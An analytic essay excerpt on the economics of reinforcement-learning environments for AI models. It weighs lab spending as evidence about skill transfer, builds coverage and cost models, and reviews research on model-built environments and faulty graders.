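Training a model in a common skill once can be cheaper than having it work the skill out again in every session. Suppose a model that has not been trained to use Slack, the office messaging program, can learn to do so, but this takes an extra 10 cents of computing each session. Barber and Denain heard of high-quality replicas of such programs costing about $300,000. If the replica, the tasks and the training together cost $3 million, the laboratory recovers its spending after 30 million sessions, which takes about seven months at a million sessions a week.

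Patel accepts this for common tools and bases his argument on company-specific knowledge. But most of the environments that Kourabi and Patel describe are copies of widely used products, including Slack, Salesforce and Gmail. A laboratory would buy these whichever view it held, so the purchases are weak evidence for his argument.

Customers also pay for reliability, and transfer that is good but incomplete leaves something to buy. Suppose direct training on expense reports would raise a model's score by G points, and existing training has already delivered a share r of that gain through transfer. If each remaining point is worth V dollars to the developer, a new environment is worth buying when

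V × G × (1 − r) > cost

With G at 30 points, V at $1 million and the cost still at $3 million, the developer should buy the environment if r is below 0.9. If V is $10 million, that threshold rises to 0.99. These values are invented, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026. At that scale, a small improvement in a widely used product could easily repay a few million dollars.

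Commercial demand also helps to explain why laboratories pay to train models to make slides. A company can sell slide-making to consultants and spend the money on AI research, however soon it expects to automate that research. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and expected demand for office-work environments to grow quickly for that reason. Coding, which is valuable for the same reasons, remains a major source of demand.

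Mercor advertises that training an open Qwen model on 1,928 tasks raised its success rate on 480 separate tasks from 16.11% to 27.29%. The test tasks probably resembled the training tasks, so this is likely a gain of about 11 percentage points on the kind of work the model was trained to do. A customer who needed that improvement would have good reason to pay for it even if the model's other skills stayed the same or got slightly worse.

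A laboratory might also buy many environments because it expects variety to produce transfer, as Amodei and Barnett and colleagues do. Some buyers' preferences fit this view. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should be similar enough to draw on common skills, which would matter little if practice on one task never helped with another. Kourabi and Patel report that laboratories want a wider range of tasks as well as more of them, and that spending has increased in photography, music and design. But a laboratory that wanted to sell to photographers would buy photography tasks even if it expected no benefit elsewhere. Kourabi and Patel also say that OpenAI feeds data from its separate projects back into mid-training and that this improves performance generally, but they don't give measurements of the improvement.

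Companies also have less flattering motives for buying data. Huxiu relays reports that Chinese companies have bought exclusive rights to data to keep it from rivals, or bought test questions to climb benchmark rankings. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as shared ones. If a laboratory pays $4 million for an environment that it could have shared for $1 million, three-quarters of the price is for keeping it from competitors, which doesn't affect how the laboratory's own models learn.

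### Environments and computing costs

If environments were the main limit on progress, one might expect laboratories to spend a large part of their budgets on them. Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on environments with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. That projection dates from 2025, when OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training that year and up to $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*.

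OpenAI has since raised its spending plans. By early 2026 it intended to spend $32 billion on training models that year and around $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Even these figures may be too low, since The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), from December, puts the company's cash burn, the amount by which spending exceeds income, roughly 80% above its forecast. But cash burn covers much more than training, so it is unclear how much of the overrun comes from training.

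Past spending was much lower. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, plus $1 billion on research compute spread over several years. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent a total of $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is money already spent, in a category that normally includes salaries, and it is close to the old $19 billion projection for 2026 only by coincidence.

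A $1 billion budget for environments would be about 5% of the old projection and 3% of the new one. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including the cost of serving customers. Half of its discussed annual budget for environments, $500 million, would be 5.6% of that.

The small share supports one reply to Patel, which is that a laboratory spending tens of billions on computing can put a few per cent into environments as a hedge, without being confident that it needs them. The hedge would be a cheap way to avoid wasting computing power on a poor set of tasks.

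The laboratories' spending is much weaker evidence that environments don't limit progress. It depends on how many good environments they can get, and if these are scarce, a laboratory may want far more than it can buy. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control as the main difficulty in producing more, and one founder said it was what held back the company's revenue. Kourabi and Patel also point out that a laboratory buys a website replica once and reuses it for later models, but pays for computing again in every training run. A year's purchases therefore understate the stock of environments that a new model trains on.

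There is also no clear sign that spending on data is falling behind spending on training. Mercor's annualised revenue roughly quadrupled in the first ten months of 2026, while OpenAI planned to spend about three and a half times as much on training in 2026 as it had forecast for 2025. However, Mercor's growth overstates the market's, because several laboratories moved most of their buying from Scale AI to other suppliers after Meta absorbed much of Scale AI.

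### How much the spending should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh the evidence. Let W be the hypothesis that transfer is weak, S the hypothesis that it is strong, and E the observation that laboratories spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on environments. Then

P(W | E) = P(E | W) P(W) / [P(E | W) P(W) + P(E | S) P(S)]

All the probabilities here are invented for illustration. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the two hypotheses are equally likely, and is 95% sure that laboratories would spend this much if transfer were weak. The result then depends on how likely the same spending would be if transfer were strong:

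| P(E given strong transfer) | Likelihood ratio | P(weak transfer given E) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.75 | 83% |
| 0.50 | 1.90 | 66% |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 54% |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 50% |

The likelihood ratio is P(E | W) divided by P(E | S). Patel's argument holds only if something like the first row is true, where a laboratory with strong transfer would rarely buy environments. The commercial reasons above make the third row more plausible. In that case, learning about the spending should raise a person's probability of W only from 50% to 54%.

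Purchases by several laboratories provide less evidence than the same number of independent decisions would. If five laboratories had decided independently, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, the combined ratio would be about 2.4 and the probability of weak transfer would rise to 70%. But the laboratories sell similar products to similar customers, hire from one another and use the same suppliers. If those shared circumstances explain the purchases, the four later purchases add almost no evidence beyond the first.

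Dividing the possibilities into weak and strong transfer also leaves out a third, that transfer becomes strong only after very broad training. A laboratory that expected this would be at least as keen to buy environments as one that expected transfer to stay weak. Suppose each possibility starts at one third, and the spending has a probability of 0.80 if a few environments are enough for strong transfer and 0.95 under each of the other two. Strong transfer from a few environments then falls to about 30%, while permanently weak transfer and transfer from breadth each rise to about 35%. The spending doesn't help distinguish permanently weak transfer from transfer from breadth, and that distinction matters most for how long demand will last.

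### Purchases that would be better evidence

A laboratory that kept buying near-copies of environments it already had would provide stronger evidence of weak transfer. Suppose a laboratory has trained its model in fifty web shops and then pays a high price for another that sells similar goods in a similar way. If the chance of this purchase is 60% under weak transfer and 10% under strong transfer, the likelihood ratio is 6, and someone who thought weak transfer was 50% likely should raise that to 86%. The price matters because a cheap copy can be worth buying even if it helps very little. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website replicas, often at about $20,000 each. Three hundred at that price would cost $6 million, about 0.02% of OpenAI's planned training bill for 2026, so it might have bought them without checking whether the first hundred were enough.

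Environments built for a single customer would bear more directly on Patel's claim. If laboratories routinely had to copy each insurer's claims system before their models could work there, this would suggest that skill with common tools was not carrying over to particular workplaces. The test would have to measure the model's ability to do the work, since a customer might also pay for its own environment for privacy or legal compliance.

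The move from mathematics towards office work is modest evidence against strong transfer from mathematics to office work. Mathematics tasks are cheap to make, so if they improved office work as much as office tasks do, a laboratory would have little reason to pay for simulated companies. One interviewee told Barber and Denain that mathematics "might be shrinking", and another, as mentioned earlier, that it transfers less well than other tasks. We can infer little from the move about transfer from office work to other fields, and part of it may have happened because models could already solve most of the mathematics problems that were easy to make.

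Purchases in fields with few paying customers would help to separate the commercial explanation from the others. A laboratory that bought bookbinding tasks, for example, could hardly expect to recover the cost from bookbinders, so it would more likely be buying variety in the hope of improving other skills. If it then cut its orders in fields it had not yet covered, while its models kept improving there, that would be good evidence that breadth had produced transfer. Cutting orders because the models had stopped improving would suggest that it had not, but outsiders could not tell from a supplier's accounts which had happened.

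Laboratories can test whether purchased data helps by running ablations, in which they train a model with and without a particular batch and compare the results. Huxiu reports that model makers in China have begun to do this and to calculate the return on the data they buy, and that some have blacklisted suppliers whose data was badly flawed. An ablation that tested the model only on the kind of work purchased would show whether the supplier had delivered. If it also tested the model on work that no purchase had covered, it would measure the held-out gain directly. A laboratory's decision to renew or cancel the order after seeing that result would be much stronger evidence about transfer than the size of the original contract.

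## How transfer strength sets the number and cost of environments needed

The number of environments a developer needs to build depends on how strongly skills transfer, how many skills its customers want, how reliable the model must be at each one, and whether partial gains from several related environments add up. In a simple model with invented numbers, whether those gains add up can matter as much as the transfer ratio.

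### A model of coverage

Suppose customers want S = 10,000 equally valuable skills. Each environment trains one skill fully and helps with 19 neighbouring skills, such as similar work in other programs. Each neighbour gets a fraction r, the transfer ratio, of the gain its own environment would provide. All other skills stay the same.

Partial gains may simply overlap. If two environments each provide half of the gain on a neighbouring skill, they may both teach the same half. A developer would then start with 500 well-spaced environments, which together reach all 10,000 skills. Each later environment raises only one skill, from r to the full gain, so with n environments (at least 500)

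share of possible gain = r + (1 − r) × n/S

Alternatively, each neighbouring environment may remove a fraction r of whatever shortfall remains. If the developer spreads its environments evenly, a skill without its own environment has about 19n/S trained neighbours, and

share of possible gain = 1 − (1 − n/S) × (1 − r)^(19n/S)

The table shows roughly how many environments it takes to reach 80% or 95% of the possible gain.

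| r | 80%, gains overlap | 95%, gains overlap | 95%, gains add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7,800 | 9,400 | 7,700 |
| 0.5 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 2,100 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 7,500 | 1,000 |

When gains overlap, strong transfer means that a few environments are enough for rough competence, but reliability takes many more. At r = 0.8, 500 environments deliver 80% of the possible gain, and reaching 95% takes another 7,000. If gains add up instead, 1,000 environments are enough for 95%.

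The experiments so far do not settle which version is more accurate. When Xi and colleagues trained an agent in a second environment, its average gain in untrained ones rose only from 3.4 to 3.8 points, which suggests that the gains overlap. Scores that keep rising over hundreds of environments suggest that gains add up, although the same curves could appear because the added environments cover more of what the tests measure. Some skills are worth far more than others, so a developer that started with the most valuable skills would get more from its first environments than the model implies.

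### Prices and computing costs

The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, gives a wider range of $50 to $10,000 in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. A task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before its margin. Foody also says some laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, his example price for legal tasks, one such customer would pay $1.2 billion a year. That is more than half the $2 billion in annualised revenue his host attributed to Mercor, so tasks in the largest orders probably cost less.

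Training on a task also uses computing power. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the cost over the life of a task as

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts × 5 training runs = $2,400

Customers paid $15 for a million tokens (words or parts of words) of output from xAI's Grok 4. When they wrote, in August 2025, attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens, which gives the lower figure of $480. The higher figure assumes another year of growth. They argue that a laboratory would be foolish to spend $2,400 of computing on a $100 task, because a poor task wastes the computing too. They therefore predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Most prices reported since are lower.

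In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates a much lower computing cost of $10 to $1,000 per task, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. Erdil and colleagues get $2,400 by assuming 320 attempts at $7.50 each. They use the price a customer pays, which is the right measure only if the laboratory could otherwise have sold the computing. If providing it costs the laboratory a third of that price, their estimate falls to $800.

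One training run by Mercor falls within Greenblatt's range. It raised a model's score in corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%, using 1,800 tasks and about $500,000 of computing, or $280 of computing per task. At $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the computing. A lab that reused the tasks in later runs would spend more on computing for the same tasks, but in a single run the tasks can easily cost more than the computing.

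The next table combines these prices with the coverage model to estimate a budget. It assumes that each environment costs $100,000 to build and has 200 tasks, and that each task takes ten expert hours, costs $1,500 and uses $2,400 of computing.

| Environments | Building cost | Computing cost | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.4 billion | $0.5 billion | 2 million |
| 2,100 | $0.8 billion | $1.0 billion | 4 million |
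| 7,500 | $3.0 billion | $3.6 billion | 15 million |
| 9,400 | $3.8 billion | $4.5 billion | 19 million |

A laboratory that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing could pay for any of these, but the expert hours are harder to find. Foody says that Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of the year. At that rate, they would need less than three months for the first row and almost two years for the last, assuming they did no work for Mercor's other customers.

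### When environments limit progress

Extra computing is useful only if a laboratory has tasks to spend it on. Environments and tasks limit progress when

tasks available × useful computing per task < computing available

If a laboratory had $10 billion of computing for reinforcement learning, and could spend $2,400 of it on each task before the model stopped learning from that task, it would need about 4.2 million tasks to use the whole budget. If it bought 50,000 tasks a month for a year, it would have 600,000, enough to use $1.4 billion. It would have to spend the rest on tasks the model had already mastered, or on something else, such as pretraining.

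Money could close much of this gap. Greenblatt calculates that $1 billion buys a million environments at $1,000 each, 10 million at $100 or 100,000 at $10,000. He is thinking of coding, where an environment often contains a single task, so his million environments are closer to a million tasks. At $2,400 of computing each, they could use $2.4 billion of computing in total.

The strength of transfer determines how varied those tasks have to be. If transfer is strong and gains add up, millions of tasks could come from about a thousand environments, with programs generating many of the tasks. The likelier limits would then be computing power and the supply of tasks hard enough for an improving model. If transfer is weak, the same number of tasks would have to cover thousands of kinds of work, and a laboratory could run out of suitable environments while it still had plenty of computing power.

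### Mechanize's forecast

Mechanize, the company that Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded, announced that it would build simulated workplaces and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". In June 2025 its founders forecast that training across thousands of varied environments would bring a jump in capability like the one GPT-3 brought in 2020, when a model could attempt new tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

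Barnett and colleagues measure the necessary training by how long people would take to do the same tasks. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, that is about six years of continuous work. Using a thousand times more computing, to match what leading developers use for pretraining, would require about 6,000 years of tasks if the method stayed the same. They put the order of magnitude at 10,000 years, comparable to the total human effort behind the video game *GTA V*. If each task takes a person ten hours, that is about 8.8 million tasks, which would cost $8.8 billion at $1,000 each.

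To get so many tasks, they propose replication training, in which a model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new program that behaves identically. The original program is the standard for grading. Developers could begin with small encryption tools and move on to websites, professional software and games. A long replication task would reward a model for reading instructions carefully, noticing its own mistakes and working until every detail is right.

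Existing software could supply a great many tasks, but nearly all of them would involve programming. In the coverage model, they could cover one group of neighbouring skills and leave most others untouched. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that good tests take a lot of engineering, that copying software exactly is an unusual task, and that models trained this way may still be poor at management and at planning outside software. They doubt that replication training would automate all work, but think it could lead to the next training method.

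Two months later, *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicted that laboratories would move from automatically generated tasks to ones that specialists spend months developing. The two forecasts are compatible if replication tasks also need expensive tests, but the first implies that laboratories need far more environments, and the second that they should pay more for each task. Both pieces end by inviting engineers to join a company that sells environments. Public experiments with up to about 2,000 environments have found gradual gains rather than a sudden jump, though they used much smaller models than the first forecast concerns.

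Greenblatt agrees that better environments will matter but doubts they will speed up progress beyond its existing trend. He thinks they already drove much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. A steady trend is the sum of many improvements, each of which may look like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and it would slow down without new ones. If companies moved more effort into environments, they would take it from other work that was probably almost as useful. He counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: deep learning at scale and possibly generative pretraining.

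Progress has since been faster than he expected. He extrapolated that within three years models would complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month, or about 167 working hours. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, so it would have to double every 5.8 months to reach that level in three years. METR's November 2026 estimate of the doubling time was 3.6 months. The faster pace counts against his forecast of steady progress, but it doesn't show that better environments caused the acceleration, since laboratories also changed their pretraining and training methods.

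### Environments built by models

Laboratories could escape the shortage of expert hours if models built the environments. Greenblatt argued in 2025 that this would happen gradually, because models would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build good ones alone. He guessed that building a new class of good environment takes engineers a few days, so a model would need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time. The longest horizon METR has measured, 27 hours at 50% reliability, corresponds to about 7 hours at 80% on the curve described earlier. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach 24 hours at 80% reliability around the middle of 2027.

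Models can already do most of the construction when they have real material to start from. In *LegoEnv*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents build 5,465 environments across 223 business applications. They count each task as an environment, so the total is far lower by the definition used here. The agents took applications from open-source code, records from public datasets, and goals from published workflow templates and operating procedures.

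At first, a capable model failed all eight attempts at 28% of the tasks in the main round of building. The grader was at fault in about half of those cases, usually because it required something that neither the request nor the business rules mentioned. Missing or inconsistent data or tools caused another quarter, and the rest were sound tasks that were too hard. The agents traced 997 repairs to 33 underlying causes and fixed them, which raised the share of tasks with at least one success from 71.6% to 88.3%. Other projects have started out worse. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that only 48.6% of tasks in raw model-generated web environments had a workable solution.

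Graders are the hardest part of an environment to automate. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write graders for 222 agent tasks, then tested the graders on thousands of right and wrong solutions. GPT-6 Astra did best when every model had the same software around it. Its graders rejected 94.6% of wrong solutions but accepted only 67.4% of right ones. Its grader for one banking task failed every correct solution the researchers tried, because its fixed list of allowed actions left out a harmless database query that the rules permitted.

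Most of the wrongful rejections that *K2-Horizon* (2026) analysed came from graders that rejected every solution to a task. Such a grader wastes computing because every attempt gets the same score. A grader that accepts only one of several valid methods is more harmful because it trains the model to avoid the others. Checking a grader against a reference solution does not always reveal the problem. The paper found that the two sometimes contained the same mistake, so the grader accepted the reference solution and rejected every correct answer.

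Human builders make such mistakes too. Yin, Chen and colleagues dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks, including all 37 from one well-known benchmark, because the published graders were faulty. Developers can sometimes avoid writing a new grader. *EnvHarness* changes how an existing environment behaves but keeps its original grader. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026) describes using models to rewrite existing simulations so that they run faster. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the game Pong for 5 cents and a simulation of a running robot for $3.26, and the researchers could check both against the originals. Savings like these are possible only where someone has already built a correct version.

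### Where the know-how comes from

The main objection to model-built environments is that somebody has to know what good work looks like. Foody told a Sequoia Capital audience that a model cannot reliably write grading criteria for its own mistakes. It might get half of the criteria right, which he considers too unreliable for training. He accepts that a weaker model can learn from tasks a stronger one creates, and that two models can test each other in fields such as cyber defence. Foody sells access to human experts, but the results on graders support part of his argument.

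There is some evidence that a weaker model can help train a stronger one. The model that wrote Jiang and colleagues' graders scored 32.3% on a benchmark of office workflows. Reinforcement learning with those graders raised a different model's score on it from 37.6% to 40.3%, though the benchmark used none of the training applications. The gain is small, and most of the individual comparisons were not statistically significant. A weaker model could still plausibly help, because writing a grader can be easier than doing the task. The builder already has the location of the hidden rule and the identity of the decoy records, which the agent has to work out.

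Jiang and colleagues also tested using a model as the source of the know-how. They replaced either the real records or the goals taken from real workflows with ones that a model invented, then trained by imitation on equal numbers of examples. The score on the same benchmark was 30.3% with real material, 28.0% with invented records and 27.3% with invented goals. The mix of work also changed when the model chose the goals. Among 3,471 goals, the number that involved deleting or archiving a row rose from 11 to 332, while the number that involved replying to helpdesk requests fell from 302 to 34. Automatic construction can therefore produce many environments that cover less of the work people want.

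*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes the objection more general. Programming is unusual because the internet contains the work itself, whereas for most jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. More efficient learning doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist. As Reed writes about a round of start-up funding, "There is no Github for closing a Series B". Simulating investors doesn't solve the problem either, because real ones may not behave as the simulation's designer expects.

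This argument is strong for negotiation or strategy, where success depends on how other people react. It is weaker for much office work, where companies write down their procedures and a program can check the resulting records. The environments in *LegoEnv* came from this kind of material. Cheaper construction would also help wherever the know-how is available. If models cut the cost of a good environment by 90%, a laboratory could build 9,400 of them for the previous cost of 940, and weak transfer would be much less of an obstacle.

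### Training only for AI research

A laboratory could also try to cover fewer skills by training models mainly to do AI research, then having them find a training method that generalises better or lets a model learn on the job. In the coverage model, this might reduce the target from 10,000 skills to 200, most of them close to the programming that models are already trained on. At the prices assumed above, the 200 environments, one per skill, would cost about $80 million to build and $96 million in computing.

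Patel compares this plan to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. He points out that people have worked on general learning for most of a century, and that an automated researcher would have to solve it while lacking a child's basic learning abilities.

A researcher can build a machine that has an ability the researcher lacks. The engineers behind Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not have beaten him themselves. An automated researcher would need to propose training methods, run experiments and recognise which method generalises best. Methods can be scored by held-out gain, the improvement on tasks left out of training. Agents work best when they have a measured result to improve, so the search for better generalisation could suit them.

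This makes the plan coherent, but current models may not be good enough to carry it out. Owen and Bye set a task on which the better of two leading models achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. Finding a method that generalises far better than today's would probably be harder than that task.

Reed raises a different difficulty, which is that automated researchers can't judge a learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. A laboratory that built environments only for AI research would not have one. But it needs far fewer environments to measure transfer than to train every skill. If gains vary between environments with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over a random sample of n environments has a standard error of

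20 / √n

With 400 environments the standard error is 1 point, which is small enough to detect a large improvement. The laboratory would have to draw those environments from the work people want done and keep them out of training.

Even a good sample would leave out work whose results nobody can grade in advance. Reed's example is choosing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort. A laboratory would have to deploy its models and wait for the results to find out whether they were getting better at such decisions.
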